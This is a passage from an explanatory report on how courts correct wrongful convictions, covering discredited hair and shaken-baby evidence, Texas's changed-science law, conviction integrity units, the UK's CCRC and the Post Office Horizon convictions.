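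After the review, it was mostly up to the defendants to seek correction. The Justice Department promised not to invoke time limits or make similar objections in federal cases, and the FBI offered free DNA tests if a court or prosecutor asked for one. But most of the testimony had been given in state trials, where the state decides whether to waive its own rules. About 17 states have some form of review, and none of them had published results by the end of 2023.

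There is no public count of the convictions that courts have reopened or overturned because of the FBI review. The FBI has never released the names of the cases, so outsiders can't trace them. NACDL's *First Convictions Vacated as a Result of the Hair Microscopy Review Project* reported that courts had vacated some convictions. In one early reversal, a Massachusetts judge granted George Perrot a new trial in January 2016, after he had spent about thirty years in prison. An FBI examiner had testified about a single hair in his case.

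Cole and colleagues found 129 exonerated people whose convictions rested at least partly on hair comparison, but FBI examiners had testified in only 19 of the 125 cases the researchers analysed. Most of the 257 defendants in the 2015 announcement have not been exonerated. Many may be guilty, and for many of the rest there may be no hair left to test.

The Justice Department had already set up a task force in 1996 on cases handled by FBI examiners whose work was in doubt. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2014) later examined how the task force had dealt with the cases of 13 examiners. One of them was Michael Malone, whose testimony had helped convict Donald Gates of rape and murder in Washington, D.C. The Washington Post reported that prosecutors did not tell Gates about the criticism of Malone for twelve years. Gates stayed in prison until DNA testing cleared him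 in 2009.

### Shaken baby syndrome

Few scientists still defend fire-pattern analysis or hair comparison, at least in the form that juries heard. But many doctors who treat injured children still think the diagnosis of shaken baby syndrome is basically sound.

In 1971 the British neurosurgeon Norman Guthkelch suggested that violent shaking could explain why some babies had bleeding around the brain but no sign of a blow. Doctors came to associate shaking with three findings, often called the triad: bleeding on the surface of the brain, bleeding at the back of the eyes, and brain swelling. Experts told juries that almost nothing could cause all three except shaking, a car crash or a fall from a great height. Many added that the child would have collapsed at once, which implicated whoever was looking after the child at the time.

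Doubts came from several directions. In 1987 Ann-Christine Duhaime and colleagues shook model infants fitted with sensors. They found that hitting the model's head against a surface produced accelerations about fifty times greater than shaking did, and that shaking alone fell below the estimated threshold for serious brain injury. (The models were crude, and the threshold came partly from experiments on monkeys.)

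In *Fatal Pediatric Head Injuries Caused by Short-Distance Falls* (2001), the pathologist John Plunkett described 18 children who died after falls of no more than ten feet from playground equipment. Twelve stayed conscious for a time before collapsing. Doctors had examined the eyes of six of the children, and four of those six had bleeding in both eyes. Other researchers linked parts of the triad to infections, clotting disorders and lack of oxygen.

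Sweden's agency for assessing medical evidence reviewed the research in 2016. It found 30 relevant studies, rated none as high quality, and concluded that there was too little evidence to say how accurately the triad identifies shaking. A major weakness of the studies was circular reasoning. If doctors treat the triad as proof of shaking, they might diagnose shaking in 95 of 100 children with the triad when only 60 were shaken. A study that relies on those diagnoses would then report that shaking causes 95% of such cases.

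Paediatric organisations disputed both the Swedish review and the wider attack. The American Academy of Pediatrics has recommended the broader term "abusive head trauma" since 2009, because blows as well as shaking can cause these injuries, but it has never withdrawn the view that shaking can kill. In a 2018 consensus statement supported by several medical societies, Arabinda Choudhary and colleagues wrote that doctors do not diagnose abuse from the triad alone, but also test for diseases, compare the injuries with the carer's account, and look for other signs such as broken ribs.

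Supporters of the diagnosis can also cite confessions. Catherine Adamsbaum and colleagues (2010) studied 29 French cases in which someone had admitted to violent shaking. Some of those people may have confessed falsely, but probably not all of them. Short falls can also kill, but very rarely; David Chadwick and colleagues (2008) estimated the risk at less than one death per million young children a year. Fatal abuse is rare too, though, so that figure alone doesn't show which is more likely in a child who has already died.

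Both sides accept that abusers do injure babies' heads and that some diseases produce similar findings. They disagree mainly about how often the full pattern of injuries appears in children who were not abused. That frequency is hard to measure because researchers rarely have independent proof of what happened. Even if doctors' current approach is reliable, that doesn't vindicate an older conviction in which the expert relied on the triad and ignored other explanations.

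In 2015 journalists at The Washington Post and Northwestern University counted about 1,600 US convictions in shaken baby cases since 2001. At least 41 parents and carers have been exonerated since 1992, according to Bedard (2025), in *District Judge Sets "Unfortunate" New Execution Date for Texas Prisoner Robert Roberson*. The number of exonerations is equal to less than 3% of the 1,600 convictions, even though it covers a longer period. It excludes people who have won a new trial but are still waiting for the outcome, and nobody knows what share of the convictions were wrong.

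One of them, Danyel Smith of Georgia, refused a 2023 offer from prosecutors to release him for time served if he admitted killing his infant son, according to 95.5 WSB's *Prosecutors appeal new trial for father convicted 24 years ago* (2026). A judge ordered a new trial in July 2026. WSB-TV's *Father granted bond after new trial ordered in alleged shaken baby death* (2026) reported that prosecutors appealed and that Smith was granted bond after more than 23 years behind bars.

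### The Texas changed-science law

In 2013 Texas became the first state to pass a changed-science law, Article 11.073 of its Code of Criminal Procedure. The case of Neal Robbins shows why legislators thought it necessary. A jury convicted Robbins in 1999 of killing his girlfriend's 17-month-old daughter, after a medical examiner testified that someone had asphyxiated her. The examiner later reconsidered, and her office changed the cause of death to "undetermined". In 2011 the Court of Criminal Appeals refused Robbins a new trial. The law then required him to show that the original testimony was false, and the court reasoned that an undetermined cause of death did not show this.

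Robbins applied again within days of the new law taking effect. He offered no new facts, but this time he won because the legal test had changed. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

Under Article 11.073, an applicant has to show that

- relevant scientific evidence is available now that he could not have found through reasonable diligence at the time of the trial, or that contradicts the science the state relied on,
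- the rules of evidence would allow a jury to hear it, and
- if the jury had heard it, he would probably not have been convicted.

He does not have to prove his innocence. The father in the fire example should win once the odds have fallen back to 25%. In 2015 legislators made clear that it can count as a change in science when the state's own expert changes their mind.

A prisoner who has already filed one application needs permission from the Court of Criminal Appeals before a trial judge can consider another.

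Texas Defender Service's *An Unfulfilled Promise* (2024) examined the 74 applications the court decided from September 2013 to December 2023. The organisation represents prisoners and opposes the death penalty, so it is not neutral, but others can check its basic counts against the court's decisions.

| Group | Applications | Won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74 | 15 | 20% |
| Sentenced to death | 25 | 0 | 0% |
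| Other sentences | 49 | 15 | 31% |
| Raised a DNA claim | 32 | 11 | 34% |
| No DNA claim | 42 | 4 | 10% |
| No lawyer | 19 | 1 | 5% |

The Texas Tribune reported that the review left out four successful applications whose records courts had expunged. Including them would raise the overall success rate to 24%.

A 20% success rate is several times the rate for ordinary state habeas applications from Texas death row, and some applicants are certainly guilty, so it is not obviously low. The death row figures are more troubling. The court dismissed 18 of the 25 applications on procedural grounds, considered the substance of the other seven, and granted none. Among the other prisoners, it considered the substance of at most 39 applications and granted 15, or 38%. At that rate, seven losses in a row would happen about 3% of the time. Death row cases may have stronger evidence of guilt, but Samuel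 Gross's estimate that about 4% of people sentenced to death are innocent gives little reason to expect that none would succeed.

The organisation's main complaint is that the court in practice demands proof of innocence. Ten of the 15 successful applicants had also won on innocence grounds or had evidence pointing to innocence. That fits the complaint, but it would also happen if innocent people tended to have the strongest applications.

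The court has dismissed many repeat applications in a standard paragraph saying that the prisoner did not meet the conditions for filing again. Without those conditions, a prisoner could delay an execution indefinitely by raising one argument at a time. In other cases, the court found that the new science would not have changed the verdict. It refused Areli Escobar on that ground, although the laboratory that tested the DNA in his case had closed because of its poor work and the prosecution agreed that he should have a new trial. A spokesperson told the Tribune that the court would not speculate about why some applicants win and others don't, and noted that not every successful claim involved DNA.

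Results since then have been similar. From January 2024 to February 2026 the court decided 17 more applications and granted two, neither from a death row prisoner, according to a Supreme Court brief by Texas Defender Service (2026). The count excludes Carmen Mejia, who also raised a changed-science claim but won on innocence, and Melissa Lucio, who lost her changed-science claim after the count ended.

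### Roark and Roberson

Andrew Roark was one of the two successful applicants. A Dallas jury had convicted him of injuring his girlfriend's baby, who survived, and he received a 35-year sentence. His lawyers argued that the baby's old brain injury had started bleeding again, KERA News reported.

Roark applied under the new law in 2014. The Dallas prosecutors agreed that he deserved relief, but the Court of Criminal Appeals refused to accept the parties' agreement and sent the case back for the trial judge to examine, according to Criminal Legal News. The court overturned the conviction in October 2024. The judges found that knowledge of shaken baby syndrome had evolved, and that the scientific testimony at a trial today "would likely yield an acquittal", as Reason quoted them. The district attorney later dropped the charges and declared Roark innocent.

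Robert Roberson was due to be executed eight days after that ruling. His two-year-old daughter Nikki had collapsed in 2002, and he said she had fallen out of bed. Doctors at his 2003 trial said only violent shaking or a blow could explain her injuries. One of them had also testified against Roark.

The court had stopped an earlier execution in 2016 so a trial judge could consider the new science. Roberson's lawyers filed 302 pages arguing that Nikki had died of severe pneumonia, made worse by prescribed drugs that suppress breathing. Prosecutors answered in 17 pages that the science had changed less than the defence claimed and that the evidence of guilt was still clear and convincing. The trial judge sided with the prosecution, and the higher court agreed in 2023.

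The day after the *Roark* ruling, the court refused to reconsider Roberson's case. Agreeing with the refusal in *Ex parte Robert Leslie Roberson*, Yeary (2024) wrote that an applicant must show that the new evidence would probably have prevented his conviction. Judge Yeary thought the case differed from *Roark* in important ways, because there was evidence that Nikki had suffered several injuries. That is the prosecution's best argument, since doubts about shaking matter much less if someone struck Nikki. Roberson's lawyers reply that the doctors mistook the effects of illness and a fall for injuries from blows.

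Another difference is that the Dallas prosecutors and judge accepted that the science had changed, while their counterparts in Anderson County did not, as The Dallas Morning News' *Could Dallas shaken baby case lead to a new trial* pointed out. Medical knowledge doesn't vary between counties, so the different outcomes probably depended partly on who held office.

Roberson avoided execution in October 2024 only because state legislators ordered him to testify before a committee on a date after the scheduled execution. A year later, a week before his new execution date, the Court of Criminal Appeals voted five to four to stop the execution and have the trial court consider his claim in light of *Roark*, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The judges limited the new proceedings to that issue, according to a summary by the state prosecutors' association, TDCAA (2025).

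In April 2026 the trial judge asked both sides for written arguments, and in June Roberson's lawyers requested a one-day hearing, according to TCADP's campaign page *Seeking Justice for Robert Roberson*. On 4 December they told the court about another Texas case, against Chandler Horak, which prosecutors had dropped in September after talking to a forensic expert and the medical examiner. KTBB's *Roberson's lawyers push for new hearing* reported that the lawyers were still asking the judge to set hearing dates.

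### Charles Flores and the hypnotised witness

Charles Flores has tried three times to challenge his 1999 conviction for murdering Elizabeth Black under the changed-science law. On the morning of the murder, a neighbour saw two men enter Black's house and described both as white with long hair. Flores is Hispanic and had short hair. A police officer who had never hypnotised anyone before then hypnotised the neighbour at her own request. Afterwards she did not pick Flores out of a set of photographs, but she identified him in court thirteen months after the crime.

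The Court of Criminal Appeals stopped his execution in 2016 and ordered a hearing on hypnosis. Judge Newell wrote that the court owed the public a clear explanation of whatever it decided. The court later refused him a new trial without giving a reason, according to *Texas' top criminal court has stymied the state's 'junk science' law* (Pitcher, 2026). In 2023 Texas banned testimony obtained through police hypnosis, but the ban did not reopen earlier verdicts.

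Flores then relied on newer memory research, which suggests that a witness's first attempt to identify someone is much more informative than a later one. Ashby reported that the court refused to consider the claim, partly because Flores had not shown that the evidence was previously unavailable. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene and gave no explanation.

The unavailability rule makes the law less helpful to a defendant whose jury heard a method that experts already distrusted than to one whose jury heard science that was accepted at the time. The American Medical Association warned in 1985 that hypnosis can produce false memories and make witnesses more confident in them. A defendant convicted in 1999 could have cited that warning at his trial, so it hardly counts as new. Flores's lawyers tried to avoid this problem by relying on the later memory research, but they could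 not persuade the court that it was new enough.

### How long the courts took

The table measures each delay from an early, prominent scientific warning.

| Case | Scientific warning | Legal result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neal Robbins (cause of death) | 2007, examiner's office changes its opinion | 2014, new trial | 7 |
| Donald Gates (hair) | 1997, official criticism of the examiner | 2009, cleared by DNA | 12 |
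| George Perrot (hair) | 2002, FBI study of hair comparison and DNA | 2016, new trial | 14 |
| Han Tak Lee (fire) | 1992, NFPA 921 | 2014, conviction overturned | 22 |
| Andrew Roark (shaken baby) | 2001, study of short falls | 2024, conviction overturned | 23 |
| Robert Roberson (shaken baby) | 2001, study of short falls | Undecided in December 2026 | 25 so far |
| Charles Flores (hypnosis) | 1985, medical association's warning | 2026, appeal refused | 41 |

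The starting dates are debatable, especially for shaken baby syndrome, where many doctors would say that no single study overturned the diagnosis. Roberson and Flores also went to trial after the warnings listed in their rows, so part of their delay is the time the science took to reach courtrooms.

The completed cases probably understate the usual wait because they leave out prisoners who are still waiting for someone to reopen their convictions. They also leave out people like Willingham, whom the state executed twelve years after NFPA 921 appeared.

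## Which errors are found, and who finds them?

Courts took decades to release some of the people whom discredited fire or hair evidence had helped to convict. Whether such errors are found seems to depend on who is looking as well as on time, because exonerations are concentrated in the places where someone is paid to search for them.

### Waiting or searching

People exonerated in the United States in 2024 had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison. The evidence may take that long to emerge by itself, or prisoners may wait that long for someone with money and legal training to look for it.

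Innocence organisations, conviction integrity units or both took part in 93 (63%) of the 147 exonerations that the National Registry of Exonerations first reported for 2024. Innocence organisations, which are mostly charities and law school clinics that represent prisoners, took part in 53. Conviction integrity units took part in 62, and the two types of group worked together on 22.

These figures don't prove that professional help led to more exonerations. The professionals may choose the strongest cases, which private lawyers would have won anyway, and the Registry accepts that it can't tell how many would have succeeded without them. The trend since 1989 is more informative, because exonerations with professional help have multiplied while those without it have stayed roughly level, apart from a few spikes around 2000. The number without professional help should have fallen if the organisations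 had simply taken over cases that other people would have won, and risen if the passage of time were enough to produce more exonerations, since far more people were serving long sentences by the 2000s than in 1989.

The locations of exonerations suggest the same thing. All 15 of Pennsylvania's exonerations in 2024 came from Philadelphia, which has about an eighth of the state's population. The city's conviction integrity unit worked on eight of them. Some concentration is to be expected, because Philadelphia has far more than an eighth of the state's murders, but the rest of Pennsylvania had no exonerations.

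The news site New York Focus (2025) found 17 county units in New York State. Brooklyn's had supported 42 exonerations, Manhattan's 17, Queens's 12 and the Bronx's 10, while nearly half of the units had supported none. Brooklyn and Queens have similar populations, yet Brooklyn's unit had supported three and a half times as many exonerations. Part of the gap is due to one Brooklyn detective, Louis Scarcella, whose cases have produced more than a dozen overturned convictions. Brooklyn's unit is also older. But these two differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

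Having a unit doesn't guarantee that anyone will search for errors. Another New York Focus article (2025) reported that most units answer only to the elected district attorney who set them up, and that no legal standards govern their work. The units turned down most of the applicants the reporters identified, often without a review and sometimes after a reinvestigation whose results they didn't explain. Rejected applicants may be more likely to talk to reporters, so the true refusal rate could be lower.

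### Why the total fell in 2025

The Registry's first count for 2025 was 97 exonerations, down from 147 for 2024. Late reporting explains little of the fall, since late additions raised the 2024 total by 7.5%, and the same increase would bring 2025 to only about 104.

The 17 drug cases linked to one Houston officer matter more, since the 2024 total would have been 130 without them. Even so, a drop from 130 to 97 is larger than chance would normally produce. If exonerations occurred independently, two years with the same underlying rate would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, though group exonerations make large swings more common.

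Fewer errors may remain to be found among old rape cases that DNA can settle. But a shrinking stock of errors should produce a gradual decline, and murder exonerations were still rising in 2024. The cases from 2025 don't look like the last of their kind either. Juries in Pennsylvania convicted Subramanyam Vedam of murder in 1983 and again in 1988. According to the Registry report reproduced in *April 14*, he was cleared after more than 40 years in prison, when his lawyers uncovered evidence against a key witness and mistakes in the analysis of the victim's bullet wounds. Those mistakes could have been found decades earlier.

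A change of prosecutors fits the timing better. Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston all elected new head prosecutors in November 2024, and the Registry warned the following spring that this might affect the trend. Cook County, which includes Chicago, has had about 440 exonerations. Under the new state's attorney, Eileen O'Neill Burke, the county's conviction integrity unit has signalled that it is unlikely to support overturning a conviction without definitive evidence such as DNA, according to the Chicago Justice Project's *The Conviction Integrity Unit Under Eileen O'Neill Burke*. That standard protects correct convictions from false retractions, but it also rules out most of the claims such units receive, which are based on coerced confessions or police misconduct.

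Hinkel and Glascock (2026), in *Cook County prosecutor fights to block exonerated people from clearing their names*, reported that Burke's office has also opposed petitions for certificates of innocence, which help exonerated people get jobs and housing. Those petitions come after a court has undone the conviction, so they don't affect the count of exonerations. Cook County had only 17 exonerations in 2024, so losing all of them would explain about half of the drop from 130 to 97.

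Lack of money does little to explain the 2025 total, but it may well reduce later ones. Minnesota's attorney general closed the state's conviction review unit in July 2026, after the federal government declined to renew its grant, according to MPR News' *Minnesota conviction review unit demise dashes hopes of some incarcerated people* (2026). More than 1,000 people had applied to the unit since 2021. It had completed five investigations and recommended relief for three men. Two were exonerated, and the third pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in return for his release. Those three recommendations compare well with the record of six other statewide units, which together had recommended relief for only six people by the end of 2023.

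About 160 cases were pending when the Minnesota unit closed. One was Adrian Riley's. He has been in prison since 1996 for three murders and says that another man confessed to them. The state's clemency board had recently turned him down, saying in part that clemency is not meant for claims of innocence. In *Herrera v. Collins*, the Supreme Court had pointed to clemency as the remedy for such claims.

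The fall is most likely due to a mix of fewer drug cases, ordinary variation and less willing prosecutors, none of which depends on how many innocent people are in prison.

### Commissions with the power to investigate

A prosecutor's unit has to criticise its own office. A few places have given the job to an independent public body instead.

North Carolina's Innocence Inquiry Commission considers only people who say they had no part in the crime and who can point to new evidence. Its staff can demand files and question witnesses under oath. If they find enough evidence, eight commissioners, including a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer, a sheriff and a victims' advocate, hold a hearing. The commissioners can send the case to three judges, who must all find clear and convincing evidence of innocence to clear the person.

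The North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 4,296 claims, 20 hearings and 16 exonerations since 2007, though its breakdown adds up to 17 people. The Commission rejects more than 60% of claims for reasons such as the jury having already heard the evidence or the complaint being about procedure.

Its most striking result was that in 30 cases the staff found files or exhibits that officials had declared missing, lost or destroyed. Some of the evidence that the Innocence Project gave up on may also have survived in storage. A determined search can therefore show that more errors are correctable than officials thought.

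The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It can obtain material from any public body, and it refers a case to an appeal court if it sees a "real possibility" that the court would overturn the conviction or sentence. Its *Facts and figures* covers its work up to September 2024. The table also includes New Zealand's much newer commission, using figures from that commission's *Criminal Cases Review Commission Receives 500th Application*.

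| Body and period | Applications | Sent to a court, or relief recommended | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRC, 1997 to September 2024 | 32,360 | 848 | 590 |
| North Carolina, 2007 to 2025 | 4,296 | 17 cases after a hearing, 6 people by other motions | 16 |
| New Zealand, to November 2024 | about 500 | 4 | 2, with 2 undecided |
| Minnesota, 2021 to July 2026 | over 1,000 | 3 | 2, plus 1 reduced charge |

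About 1.8% of applications to the CCRC have ended in a successful appeal, compared with fewer than 0.4% of claims in North Carolina. The CCRC's successes include reduced sentences and appeals won on legal errors, and an English court can quash an unsafe conviction without deciding whether the person is innocent, so the two rates can't be compared as measures of how well each finds innocent people. New Zealand's first success also involved a legal error, because the courts had convicted a man as an adult although he was fifteen at the time of the offence.

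According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), the CCRC received a record 1,841 applications that year and made 45 referrals, up from 31. Courts allowed 22 of the 28 appeals they decided, compared with 18 of 27 the year before (CCRC, 2025). Again, not all the referrals concerned factual errors. Five of the 45 concerned an abolished kind of indefinite prison sentence, and by late September The Justice Gap's *25 IPPs referred to Court of Appeal this year* reported 25 such referrals in 2026.

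The yearly number of referrals has varied widely. It fell to 12 about a decade ago, according to The Justice Gap, a British magazine on law and justice. The almost fourfold rise since then came mainly from changes in the kinds of case the CCRC looked for and how readily it referred them. The number of wrongful convictions from past decades can't have grown that much.

Courts have allowed about 71% of the appeals that the CCRC sent them. This rate is weaker evidence of timidity than critics suggest. They reason that a body with such a high success rate is presumably turning away many cases with a smaller but real chance, but the CCRC could refer some long shots and still have the same rate. If 75 of every 100 referrals had an 88% chance of success and the other 25 had a 20% chance, courts would allow 71 on average. To find out whether the CCRC refuses too many cases, we have to look at the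 ones it refused.

### Andrew Malkinson and Peter Sullivan

In 2004 a jury convicted Andrew Malkinson of raping a woman in Greater Manchester. The case rested on eyewitnesses. In 2007 scientists found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing, and two years later Malkinson applied to the CCRC. It had not ordered more DNA tests or obtained the police file when it refused to refer his case in 2012. It refused again in 2020. The charity APPEAL then arranged new tests, which prompted the CCRC to commission its own. The DNA matched a man in the national database, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in July 2023.

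Malkinson had spent 17 years in prison. He could have applied for release after about seven, but he maintained his innocence. The evidence survived by luck, because the police had disposed of the victim's clothing and only the samples in a forensic archive remained.

The most important fact in Malkinson's favour was on file for sixteen years before a court acted on it. A review by the barrister Chris Henley concluded that Malkinson could have been cleared almost a decade earlier.

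The CCRC had received a similar warning before. It twice refused to order DNA tests for Victor Nealon, who had been convicted of attempted rape. His lawyers had the clothing tested, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 2013. When Henley asked for details of the internal review that was supposed to have followed, the CCRC could find no record of one and concluded that nobody had done it.

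The CCRC's chair, Vera Baird, has acknowledged a "massive loss of confidence" and said that staff might have missed other cases just as bad (The Justice Gap, *Growing backlog of cases stuck at CCRC for over two years*). The CCRC is now rechecking its files. It identified 5,695 applications from people convicted of rape or murder before 2016 and set aside 55% in which nobody disputed who had done the act, such as rape cases about consent, leaving 2,553. By March 2026 staff had examined 728 of these and made further inquiries in 69. Three had produced new forensic evidence, some of which supported the conviction.

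The small number of results is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that the CCRC did not overlook dozens of cases like Malkinson's. But these results are early, and the low number could also mean that the samples are gone. The search covers only people who once applied, whereas Virginia tested old evidence whether or not anyone had asked.

Outside inspectors examined 60 of the CCRC's cases in January 2026 and found that caseworkers had reached sound conclusions in all of them. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, which would mean about 70 wrong decisions among the 1,463 cases the CCRC completed in the year. Inspectors reading a file may also fail to notice an inquiry that nobody thought to make.

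Peter Sullivan's case is the CCRC's best recent success, but here too the CCRC rejected his first application, made in 2008. He then went to the Court of Appeal himself to challenge the bite-mark evidence from his trial, and lost. When he applied to the CCRC again in 2021, it ordered the test that cleared him.

Optimists can fairly cite this case, because better science made the difference. But British laboratories had adopted a more sensitive DNA method by the mid-2010s, and nobody tried it on Sullivan's samples until he had applied a second time. An earlier test might not have worked. If it would have, he spent several of his 38 years in prison because nobody had asked for one.

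Applicants increasingly have to apply without a lawyer. About 30% once had one, according to the Law Gazette, but only 7.8% did in the year to April 2025, and the share has since fallen below 7%. Even an investigation that favours the applicant may not lead to a quick decision. The Justice Gap's *Danny Major finally returns to the Court of Appeal* reported in late 2026 on a former police officer whose case was back in court ten years after a report had appeared to vindicate him.

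Reform is under way but slow. In February 2025 the Law Commission, which advises the government on changing the law in England and Wales, provisionally proposed that the CCRC should refer cases based on its own view of them rather than a prediction of what the court will do. The main reason, the Justice Gap reported, is that predicting the court's decision may lead staff to investigate too narrowly. In *Criminal appeals*, the Law Commission also asks whether a national archive should take over storing trial evidence, which could prevent losses like that of the clothing in Malkinson's case. The Law Commission planned a final report for 2026. In July 2026 the CCRC still said it expected the work to shape its future, and any recommendations will need the government's agreement.

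Canada's Parliament voted in December 2024 to create a commission that can send a case back to the courts if it reasonably believes a miscarriage of justice may have occurred. Until then, a government minister had made these decisions. The new commission had not started work by January 2026, according to the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission, whose director had testified in favour of the idea. The North Carolina commission lists "preserving its existence" among its activities for 2025. State senators proposed a budget that year that would have abolished it.

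### The Post Office convictions

The largest known group of wrongful convictions in modern Britain became known mostly through journalists and a civil lawsuit. From 1999, Post Office branches used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

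A jury that sees one branch with £20,000 missing has little reason to blame the software, but someone who sees all the cases together has much more. Suppose a company normally prosecutes six branch managers a year, then installs a new accounting system and prosecutes 50. The system may be much better at detecting theft, or it may be reporting losses that never happened. The jump alone is a reason to test the system, but no individual jury knows about the other 49 cases.

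*Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Eventually 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. The lawsuit gave their experts access to Fujitsu's internal log of known errors, and in December 2019 the judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The CCRC received its first applications from subpostmasters in 2015 and made its first referrals in 2020, after the civil judgment. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one ruling.

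By early 2024 the courts had cleared only about 100 people. A television drama about the scandal then caused a public outcry, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions by statute. Scotland passed its own law, and the SCCRC, the CCRC's Scottish counterpart, reported that 11 people in its cases had their convictions quashed under it in 2024–25. That year the SCCRC referred three cases to the High Court after a full review.

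The statutes worked quickly because nobody had to examine individual cases. They therefore almost certainly cleared some people who did steal, which ministers accepted in order to clear the rest. The Westminster statute also left out people whose cases the Court of Appeal had already considered, so anyone who had appealed and lost was worse off than someone who had never appealed.

The Post Office case shows that a wrongful conviction can be corrected without physical evidence of the crime, but correction does require surviving records and someone who compares one case with another. Winston Trew went to prison in 1972 on the evidence of a London detective, Derek Ridgewell. A court jailed Ridgewell for theft in 1980, but nobody reviewed the arrests he had made, and the Court of Appeal quashed Trew's conviction only in 2019. *Trew's Law* (Akoo, 2026) describes APPEAL's current campaign for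 an automatic review of convictions linked to any police officer who goes to prison.

The CCRC has begun to look for some groups of cases itself. In May 2026 it referred for appeal the convictions of a girl known as Ms AB, its first such referral since a national report on grooming gangs called for a review of convictions of child victims. It has also referred three Post Office cases that predate the Horizon computer system.

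### Guilty pleas and short sentences

About 95% of felony convictions in the United States follow guilty pleas, and an innocent person can have good reason to plead guilty. A defendant who thinks a trial has a 50% chance of ending in a ten-year sentence faces five years on average, so an offer of one year looks attractive. An offer of immediate release, as in many of the Harris County drug cases, is even harder to refuse.

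A guilty plea makes the error difficult to undo. The defendant has usually given up most grounds of appeal, no witness has testified, and judges treat the plea as a confession. In North Carolina, five of the eight commissioners can send a case to the judges if the prisoner went to trial, but all eight must agree if the prisoner pleaded guilty. In England and Wales, people who plead guilty in a magistrates' court, which deals with less serious crime, generally can't appeal against conviction. The CCRC can help them only in exceptional circumstances. In its latest year, 189 of these cases seemed to meet that test, and it looked at them more closely.

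Some people who pleaded guilty later clear their names, often because of what investigators learned about someone else. The National Registry of Exonerations describes Willie Gaderson, who pleaded guilty to a drug offence in Houston in 2016. He was exonerated in 2025, after investigators had tied the officer in his case to misconduct in other cases. An innocent person arrested by an officer whom nobody investigated would not have such evidence to support their claim.

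People with short sentences are even less likely to find help. Only one of the 147 exonerations in 2024 was for a misdemeanour, the less serious category of crime in the United States. The law professor Alexandra Natapoff estimated in 2018 that American prosecutors file about 13 million misdemeanour cases a year. If a third end in conviction and only one conviction in a thousand is wrong, courts convict more than 4,000 innocent people every year.

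Many innocence organisations take only clients with years left to serve. It makes sense for lawyers to put a prisoner serving life ahead of someone with a fine or a month in jail, but as a result the known errors are mostly those that kept people in prison for a long time. The same pattern appears in Britain, where magistrates' courts handle more than nine in ten criminal cases but supplied only about a fifth of the CCRC's latest applications from England and Wales. Baird says the CCRC's data suggest that women, particularly those on short sentences, are less likely to appeal.

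### Errors that leave no record

Most recent exonerations did not depend on DNA, but this does not fully answer the pessimists' complaint that courts correct only errors with a testable trace, because many of these exonerations depended on a different kind of trace. In 95 of the 147 cases from 2024, police or prosecutors had failed to disclose evidence that favoured the defence, so there was a document or a witness for a later investigator to find. Including other abuses, such as tampering with witnesses, the Registry found official misconduct in 71% of the cases.

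Misconduct may be less common among wrongful convictions than among exonerations, where its share is 71%. Withheld evidence gives a prisoner both new facts and a constitutional claim, so these errors are easier to correct. Suppose misconduct occurs in only a third of wrongful convictions, but investigators expose those errors five times as often as others. The odds that an exoneration involves misconduct are then 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%.

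Honest errors are the hardest to find. For example, a robbery victim may sincerely identify the wrong person, and the police may record the identification accurately. Such a case has no hidden file to uncover and usually no biological sample to test. The prisoner's best hope is that the real robber confesses or another witness comes forward. More money for investigators would help some of these prisoners, but many cases would still end with one person's word against another's.

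### Wrongful acquittals

American courts can almost never correct a false acquittal. In England, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 allows an acquitted person to be retried for about thirty grave offences, including murder and rape. A retrial requires new and compelling evidence, the chief prosecutor's consent, and a finding by the Court of Appeal that it is in the interests of justice.

Billy Dunlop was the first person convicted under it. Two juries had failed to reach a verdict on whether he murdered Julie Hogg in 1989, and the court then formally acquitted him. He later confessed, but before the 2003 Act prosecutors could charge him only with perjury. He pleaded guilty to the murder in 2006. Tiny traces of blood and fibres on a jacket helped to convict Gary Dobson in 2012 of the racist murder of Stephen Lawrence, sixteen years after his acquittal.

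Prosecutors have rarely used the power. The Law Commission has asked whether to extend it to more sexual offences and some older crimes. No body like the CCRC looks for false acquittals, and a guilty person who has been acquitted would be unlikely to apply to one.

Almost all corrections therefore change a guilty verdict to not guilty. In a hypothetical 1,000 trials, 800 defendants are guilty and 200 are innocent. The courts convict 700 of the guilty and 10 of the innocent, which makes 100 false acquittals and 10 false convictions. Later reviews clear 5 of the 10 innocent prisoners and mistakenly clear one guilty person. The share of convictions that are correct rises from 98.6% to 99.3%, but the share of all verdicts that are correct rises only from 89% to 89.4%, because the 100 false acquittals remain.

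This asymmetry is deliberate in most legal systems, which treat punishing an innocent person as much worse than letting a guilty one go. That is a good reason for it, but corrections therefore move verdicts towards acquittal, which makes them more accurate only when the person cleared is innocent.

Clearing an innocent person can also help convict the real offender. He has usually never stood trial for the crime, so the ban on double jeopardy doesn't protect him. One of the North Carolina commission's investigations has led to another person's conviction. Often, though, it is too late to prosecute, as in Jesse Eldridge's case, where the neighbour whose DNA was found had died.

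## Do civil verdicts about harm get corrected?

In a civil injury case, every factual error harms either the plaintiff or the defendant, whereas a false acquittal in a criminal case at least spares the person on trial.

US civil juries decide by the preponderance of the evidence, a lower standard of proof than criminal juries use. The plaintiff wins if her claim is more likely true than not. If jurors judge probabilities well, this rule keeps the total number of errors as low as possible. Suppose 100 plaintiffs each have a 60% chance of being right. If juries find for all of them, about 40 verdicts will be wrong, whereas if juries required proof beyond reasonable doubt, all 100 would lose and about 60 would be wrong.

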